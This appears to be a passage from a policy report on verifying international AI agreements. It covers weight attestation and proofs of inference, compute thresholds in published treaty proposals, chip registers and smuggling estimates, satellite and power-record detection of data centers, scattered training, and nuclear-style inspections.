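Testers can record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A chip could later attest that it had loaded weights with the same fingerprint. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates a version of this as feasible in the near term, in which a protected area of the hardware confirms that a specific model produced a given output. Cloud companies already have much of the hardware, but *Beyond Training* found that Google's and Amazon's main AI services did not offer this feature to users,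 and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a feature.

An operator could instead supply mathematical evidence with each answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier protocols. It gains this speed by guaranteeing less than they do. A user can detect a model whose behavior differs substantially from the intended one, but a model altered to misbehave only on one rare request might pass.

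The parties also need to agree on what counts as the same model. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes its weights, perhaps with little effect on its behavior. But an operator could make a model far more dangerous without changing its weights, by giving it internet access or much more time to reason. The commitment should therefore also cover the tools, instructions and safeguards used during testing. Even if the system in use exactly matches the one tested, the tests themselves may have been inadequate.

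### A cap on the share of compute for research

A company might promise to use no more than 30% of its compute for capability research, work intended to make its models more capable. An auditor could compare the company's job register with its total chip-hours, then read the code and plans for a sample of jobs to check whether the company had labeled them fairly. The company might publish the totals in a compute allocation disclosure.

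Most of the arguments would be about whether to label a job as safety work or capability research. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Testing whether a model can design viruses is safety work, but the company may use the results to improve the model's knowledge of biology. Two honest auditors could disagree about either job, and the company would have an incentive to choose the label that suits it. The agreement would need worked examples and a rule for mixed cases, such as counting any job that improves a general model as capability research.

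A cap set as a share of compute also lets a company whose total compute increases fivefold do five times as much capability research while staying at 30%. A fixed cap on chip-hours would prevent this growth, but it might have to be very low. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms, and recommends combining caps with other measures such as legal frameworks.

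### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues, writing for the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, divide methods for checking such claims into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) divides them similarly, with separate categories for software, hardware and whistleblower protections.

Oversight relies on people such as auditors and inspectors, who examine records, question staff and visit sites. It suits commitments that require judgment, such as a cap on capability research. Audits vary widely in depth, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard assurance levels so that readers would know what a given audit can and can't establish. Inspectors also need special tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without them, an inspector in the same room as a computer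 can learn essentially nothing about its computations.

Proof relies on cryptography. The operator runs an agreed program on its private data and gives the verifier the result, along with evidence that the right program ran on the right data. The verifier never sees the data itself, as Lawfare explains. Dong also favors this approach in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's CISS, and says cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

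Infrastructure means equipment in or around the data center that makes cheating difficult or leaves a record of it. It could include devices that record network traffic, or a secure site where both countries can repeat a sample of the declared work. Each side would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

A single commitment may need all of these methods, such as a commitment to run only inference on certain chips. The infrastructure is the chips' slow connections. Inspectors would check that nobody had added a faster cable, and a cryptographic proof could show which model the chips were running.

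Most of these tools still need work. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of their approaches needed years of research and development before they could be used, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, reaches a similar view in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026). If governments agreed to halt training now, operators would probably have to switch off their data centers, with inspectors and satellites checking that they had, until better tools allowed them to restart.

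### The thresholds in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Four set thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The other four leave the thresholds open. In the table, H100 figures in brackets assume 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip.

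| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Processing speed banned above | Processing speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
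| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

In the plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, "regulated" means that an operator needs a license, while in the draft by Scher and colleagues it means that the operator must accept monitoring.

The limits in the proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Grok 4's training run would be far above the lowest limit but only half the highest, so the plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre could allow it under a license. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

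The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the number of FLOP the cluster performs each second. If an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, ten thousand H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. Sixteen H100s need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but they reach 10²² in about 18 days.

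Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use, so they calculate that sixteen H100s would need only two years and 7.3 days respectively. A cautious verifier should plan for these shorter times. Even on the slower estimate, someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could reach the monitoring threshold within weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

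By the same arithmetic, ten thousand H100s can perform about 126 times the 10²⁴ limit in a year, so a forbidden run could take less than 1% of their time. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours before the accounts alone could rule out a violation. If the verifier relied on monthly visits instead, the operator would have time for about ten forbidden runs between visits.

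A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to check at this site. Ten thousand H100s would need almost eight years to reach it, so a verifier could rule out a violation for now by counting the chips and confirming that they weren't connected to others. Miotti and colleagues would allow no system faster than ten thousand H100s. At Aguirre's higher maximum speed, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 290 days.

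### Why thresholds age

Better algorithms make any compute threshold less effective over time, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, collects three other estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year from models released between 2023 and 2025, and predicts about 20-fold over the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

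Suppose a certain model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold each year, it would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. It would take two years if the yearly reduction were tenfold, and less than 14 months if it were 60-fold. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could complete a 10²² FLOP training run in 18 days.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI looks at how few resources later developers need to match an existing ability, and includes training after the initial stage. The data are also poor. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, concedes that progress might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers estimated. Companies can also train models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

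Some of the gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. If a treaty leaves today's best models in use, developers could still use them to train smaller ones.

Reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage can also add a great deal to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on this later training with a smaller model. It also reports that models that reason before answering were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

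A model can also perform better by using more compute on each question, which a training threshold doesn't count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance. That is sensible, but hard to write into a limit on training, because nobody knows in advance how long people will run the finished model.

A treaty might itself slow this erosion. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements work this way, developers who can't do larger runs will get less from them, and the threshold will last longer than past trends suggest. But the experiments were tiny, and better training data might help small runs as much as large ones.

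Otherwise, the parties will have to keep lowering the threshold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Each reduction would also bring smaller clusters under the agreement, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding hidden clusters will become the hardest part of enforcement.

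### Compute limits, capability tests and safety cases

Despite these problems, compute is useful to limit because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They compare their compute limit to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical cap leaves less room for argument than a ban on "dangerous" tests would.

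Compute is also still strongly linked to ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* concludes that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. But its model excludes the possibility of AI improving itself very rapidly through software alone, which many supporters of a slowdown fear.

An agreement could instead cover any model that reaches a certain score on a capability test. The United States already has such a rule in Executive Order 14409, which uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to define a "covered frontier model", according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*. A capability test could catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But it would be harder to use in a treaty, because China couldn't check results on a classified test, and developers could train their models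 to do well on a published one.

Testing a finished model may also come too late. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if an operator deleted a dangerous model, it might be unable to prove that no copies remained.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case. Training runs could then be allowed or stopped based on their safety, whatever their size. But researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to agree on what a convincing case would contain. The verifier would also have to confirm that the operator was following the safety case wherever the model ran.

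For now, it makes sense to use compute to decide which training runs the verifier examines, and capability tests to decide whether those runs may continue. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does some of this. For permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, its technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

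## Counting AI chips and finding data centers

A verifier can only check a limit on training at data centers it knows about, so it needs an inventory of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware that could be used to break an agreement must be under control. The verifier must therefore stop monitored data centers from doing forbidden work, make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored data center, and find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

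Finding undeclared chips gets harder as thresholds fall, because a small data center looks much like any other building. Yet two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, contain no measures for finding hidden sites.

### The first declaration

Scher and Thiergart would begin with a register in which each government reports where its AI chips are and who owns them. Inspectors would then visit the sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips at a site but has moved 500 of them elsewhere. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 50 are missing, the inspector would have to pick about 600 for the same chance. But sampling the listed chips can't reveal any that the operator left off the list.

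An operator could also move chips after inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest security cameras, perimeter controls, and gathering the chips at a few sites, where their current owners could keep using them. All of this is possible with existing technology. Chips that report their own location might later replace some inspections, but they would need better security first.

A few companies could supply most of the first declaration. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, scientific laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership.

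Owners often rent out their chips, so the register should also record who uses them. For example, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely accessing Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Outside estimates are too rough to confirm a national total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, including what its companies rent through the cloud, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If China declared two million, that figure would fall within the range even if the true total were four million.

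### Following new chips from the factory

Future chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

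An inspector could record each chip's identity at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered site. At each stage the accounts have to balance, much as they do for nuclear material:

chips at the end = chips at the start + arrivals − departures − chips destroyed

A shortfall means that somebody has lost, stolen or miscounted chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would also, by default, refuse any transfer to an unmonitored site, and they would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track. They think this would be enough today. If thresholds fell, thieves would need fewer chips, but inspectors would still be tracking each chip.

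Secret factories are less of a worry for now because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. Lower thresholds would eventually make simpler chips dangerous too, along with the simpler factories that can produce them. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factories to be easier to find than the data centers that use the chips.

The choke points are mostly in the United States and countries friendly to it, which could track Nvidia's output without Beijing's help. But to count Huawei's chips, inspectors would need China's permission to enter its factories. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But China is expanding its own memory production. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies in usable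 high-bandwidth memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, so a verifier shouldn't rely on memory makers remaining a choke point.

China would also need a reason to believe the records from other countries' factories. It could ask to send inspectors to TSMC, but Taiwan's government might well refuse to admit them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be harder than tracking the chips.

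Delaying a register of AI chips would leave inspectors with more chips to find later. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so each quarter of delay would add more chips than the last.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States already tries to control where AI chips go, and many have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

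Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips allegedly diverted or missing in court cases and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted allegations that might be wrong and allowed for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's gray market by the likely sales of each. The median results were about 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close, but both methods depend on guesses about how much journalists and investigators miss.

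A chip register could catch discrepancies like the one at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s, since most seem to be recent models. Some may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did. Under a treaty, the company would have to show inspectors where the chips were.

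American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a company that had no room to store or use so many servers. A verifier could have noticed this by comparing the company's purchases with the size and power supply of its buildings, without finding any of the smuggled chips.

Small purchases are harder to notice. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. Buyers often hid restricted Nvidia chips in large orders that covered many products. Fifty-six chips are too few to matter to a frontier project, but they are more than three times the number that the draft treaty by Scher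 and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored.

Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to smuggling under a treaty. Export controls don't include a register of every chip, and reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have little to fear once the chips arrive. A treaty would oblige Beijing to enforce the rules too. But a government that decided to cheat could do far more than private brokers have done.

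### How many chips could be hidden

Epoch AI's public data give a rough idea of how many chips outsiders can account for. Koopmanschap and Barten start with a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

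They describe these units as chips, but the units are probably amounts of computing power, because ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of full speed, a million H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. They would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in 42 minutes.

A million is not a firm upper bound either, because the subtraction counts only chips without a known owner. A government could order a company to move some of its chips to a secret site, and Epoch AI's data would still list them under the company's name. Epoch AI's main China category also leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would raise China's total from 1.12 million to about 1.8 million.

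Small errors also make a large difference to the remainder. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated that category by around a million H100-equivalents, which was only about 5% of the world total but about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. The other 17.2 million weren't necessarily hidden, since at least 12.7 million had a known owner and Epoch AI had looked only for large sites. It has since found many more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its coverage on 3 December 2026 at 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, so the share at sites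 it hasn't located could be from about a fifth to 70%.

### Searching for sites from above

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, news story, social media post or existing database, then looks for it in satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings, which looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

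Someone looking for a secret site has no such announcement to start from. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well a search would work for sites of three sizes if the operator made no effort to hide them. The data center counts in the table come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought they had probably missed some, particularly in China.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What has similar cooling or power use | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
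|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, but its cooling equipment is normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not stand out in this way, because many ordinary buildings have the same chillers. One hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

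The evidence that satellite searches work down to 10 megawatts comes from one experiment. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can't establish the smallest site that anyone could detect. More effort might turn up smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have methods that don't appear in public research.

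A search program also has to avoid false alarms. If a country had five million commercial buildings and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 5,000 buildings to rule out. Satellites are therefore more useful for choosing where to look than for proving that a site exists.

Even some large data centers lack the usual signs. Epoch AI points out that a standard Amazon building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Thirty thousand Trainium2 chips are equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, though Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can still reliably find data centers half that size. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat.

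A given amount of computing also needs less power as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do about four times as much computing after three years yet look the same from above.

Inefficient chips are easier to find because they need more power to do the same amount of computing. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now ranks as the largest AI data center at 1,246 megawatts, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capacity of 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A secret Chinese project that used Huawei's chips would need roughly two and a half times as much power as one that did the same computing with Colossus 2's chips, and would have that much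 more heat to get rid of.

Thermal images can help show whether a building is operating. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared particularly promising because large amounts of heat are hard to hide. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from its cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and a thermal image doesn't show whether the machines producing the heat are mining bitcoin or training an AI.

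All of this is less reliable if an operator tries to hide a data center, which it might do by building underground or disguising the waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Sensors on the ground could pick up vibrations from an underground site's cooling equipment, but someone would first need to know roughly where to put them.

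A declared data center may be an even better place to hide chips, since its cooling equipment and power use would surprise nobody. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities. Inspectors with a data center's plans could make sure it had no hidden rooms full of chips.

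### Power, trade and financial records

A data center uses nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A verifier with access to a utility's records could look for this pattern, although some other customers also show it. The utility would certainly notice a customer drawing 10 megawatts, but that customer might be a smelter or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified. A customer drawing 0.1 megawatts could be almost any business with large refrigerators.

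Power records are most useful when combined with satellite images. An ordinary-looking warehouse that uses 10 megawatts around the clock is worth inspecting, even if neither its appearance nor its power use would justify a visit alone. But a hostile government can withhold the records, and a site that generates its own power won't appear in them. Such sites may become common for innocent reasons, as American data centers increasingly generate their own power.

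Both the exporting and importing countries record a shipment, so their trade records can be checked against each other. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling. However, it can't be used to determine which servers contained restricted chips or where they went, and it would not have appeared if China had left the imports out of its figures.

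Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for surges in a region's chip imports that its declared data centers can't account for. Governments already track some sensitive goods after export. The US State Department's Blue Lantern program, for example, checks buyers of American defense equipment before a sale and sometimes again after delivery. Customs data would miss chips made in the country that uses them, so monitoring imports works least well for Huawei's chips.

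Banks could also flag unusually large payments for AI hardware, as they already flag transactions that might involve money laundering. One such report from an American bank in the early 2010s led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Shell companies can obscure who is paying, but buying 10,000 chips still costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Data centers also need many other specialized parts, and the records of companies that supply them might reveal a site whose chips came from old stock.

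### Training across scattered sites

Several small sites can train one model together. In the usual method, each site has a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The sites regularly exchange and combine their updates to keep the copies the same. If the connections are slow, they can exchange updates less often, but this usually makes training less efficient.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart feared that a government might divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites and accept a penalty of, say, 30%. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be smaller than any that Clymer's program was shown to find. Google had already trained Gemini 1 and 1.5 across multiple data centers by then.

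Newer evidence suggests that the penalty could be much lower. In December 2025, China opened a research network that connects 40 cities with more than 34,000 miles of optical fiber. The network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-center company Introl. This is a claim about the network, and a frontier model trained over it would be far better evidence. A secret project might also have to use slower connections.

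A government that wanted to avoid detection would probably accept the delay from splitting a training run across many sites. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s in one building would take about 145 days to repeat Grok 4's training run. The same chips spread across twenty sites would take about 148 days at 98% of the single-site efficiency. If spreading them out made the work take 30% longer, the run would take about 188 days, or six extra weeks.

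Scattered training is most useful for evading a high threshold. Those 100,000 chips would take most of a year to reach a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and no small site could do it alone. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an operator wouldn't need a network. A single site with 5,000 H100s would pass that limit in about six days, and one with 1,000 in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be hard to tell from an ordinary building even if nobody tried to hide it.

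Hiding chips at many sites gives a verifier more chances to find some. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, a verifier would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would leave 95% of the chips hidden, but it would prove that the declaration was false and justify a much more intrusive search. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, though, because an operator good enough to hide one site could probably hide the others the same way.

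This problem is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. Non-AI work uses more than 80% of data centers' electricity, and some data centers contain secret government networks. Inspecting every medium-sized data center would therefore cause a lot of friction and mostly turn up ordinary servers. A chip register avoids this and works no matter how many buildings the operator uses.

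Counting AI chips and finding data centers would be of little use if people could train dangerous models on gaming hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a network of thousands of consumer devices would undermine safeguards designed for AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave such devices out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies or whistleblowers would probably notice anyone assembling enough of these devices for a large training run. Tracking every gaming computer would be possible in principle but would intrude on the privacy of millions of people who have nothing to do with AI development.

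## Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

Satellite images and customs records can lead a verifier to a data center, but someone has to go inside to confirm how many chips it holds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible today, though it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also spend most of their time at sites that a government has declared. To learn about hidden sites or research that needs few chips, a verifier depends largely on people who know about them and are willing to talk.

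### A visit to a declared data center

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, but published proposals describe much of what its inspectors would do. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The government would update it every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Broken chips would stay on the register until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. Otherwise, an operator could explain any missing chip by claiming it had failed.

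On arrival, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. Checking 60 chips would probably reveal a 5% shortfall, and checking 600 would probably reveal a 0.5% shortfall. At five minutes a chip, the smaller sample would take five hours and the larger one 50.

Inspectors would also look for signs that someone had altered the hardware, and might take a few chips away for laboratory tests. Brundage and colleagues include destructive testing in the highest level of their proposed standard for AI audits, but consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

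Before leaving, inspectors could photograph the cabling and put numbered seals on the server cabinets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities to show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. Data centers would be harder to seal than stores of nuclear material, because technicians regularly open the cabinets to replace failed parts. The operator would have to record each repair and explain each broken seal.

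Inspectors would then compare the site's job records with its declaration. Wasil and colleagues suggest that they also read the chips' activity logs, if there are any. Logs are weak evidence on their own because an operator can falsify them. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could make one large training run look like several small ones. To check whether the recorded work took place, a verifier would have to repeat some of it, ideally in a neutral data center.

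Between visits, cameras can show whether anyone adds, removes or rewires chips. The IAEA has more than 1,400 of them, and inspectors at an AI project could leave other sensors too. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers video tours that an auditor directs remotely. These cost less than a visit but are easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated video. Inspectors would therefore want to install their own cameras and check them in person.

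Inspectors could stay permanently at the most important sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. Private companies can tolerate this, although those inspectors work for the companies' own government rather than a rival one.

### Routine, short-notice and challenge inspections

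A routine inspection checks a declared site at a time the operator can usually predict. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026), or a little over two per facility. At that rate, AI inspectors could confirm how many chips a site had but would know little about what the chips did between visits. Ten thousand H100s could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

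In a short-notice inspection, the verifier names the site only shortly before its team arrives, so the operator has little time to prepare. The number of visits still matters. New START, the most recent treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If a country had 200 declared data centers and faced the same quota, a given site would have at most a 9% chance of a visit in any year, a risk some operators might take.

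In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a site, declared or not, where one government suspects another of cheating. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they can come on 12 hours' notice and the accused country can't refuse. But no government has ever requested one, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to request these inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. Even Syria's use of chemical weapons did not prompt one.

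The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes challenge inspections but makes them easier to block than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, so any country with a seat on the council could veto an inspection of its own territory. The accused country would also have to approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its own executive council vote to stop it.

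If the council agreed, the country would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Removing 10,000 chips unnoticed would then be very hard, but a day is plenty of time to stop a training run and delete its files. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If a satellite search wrongly flagged 5,000 buildings there, inspectors would need 250 years to visit them all, so they would have to save challenge inspections for much stronger leads.

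Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. The host could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but the refusal would itself be evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in nuclear nonproliferation, others may presume that a country that won't cooperate is cheating.

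### What earlier inspectors caught and missed

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reviews several security agreements and a case of non-compliance with each. Four are especially relevant to inspections.

| Agreement | Inspections | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The IAEA checks declared sites and investigates suspicious ones | Iran built up a secret nuclear program, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 |
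| New START | 18 a year for each side | Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine visits, and challenge inspections on 12 hours' notice | Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and lost some of its rights as a member |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it |

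The overall nuclear record is better than these cases suggest. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems that states widely adopted. Those systems also detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though undiscovered violations would not appear in this record.

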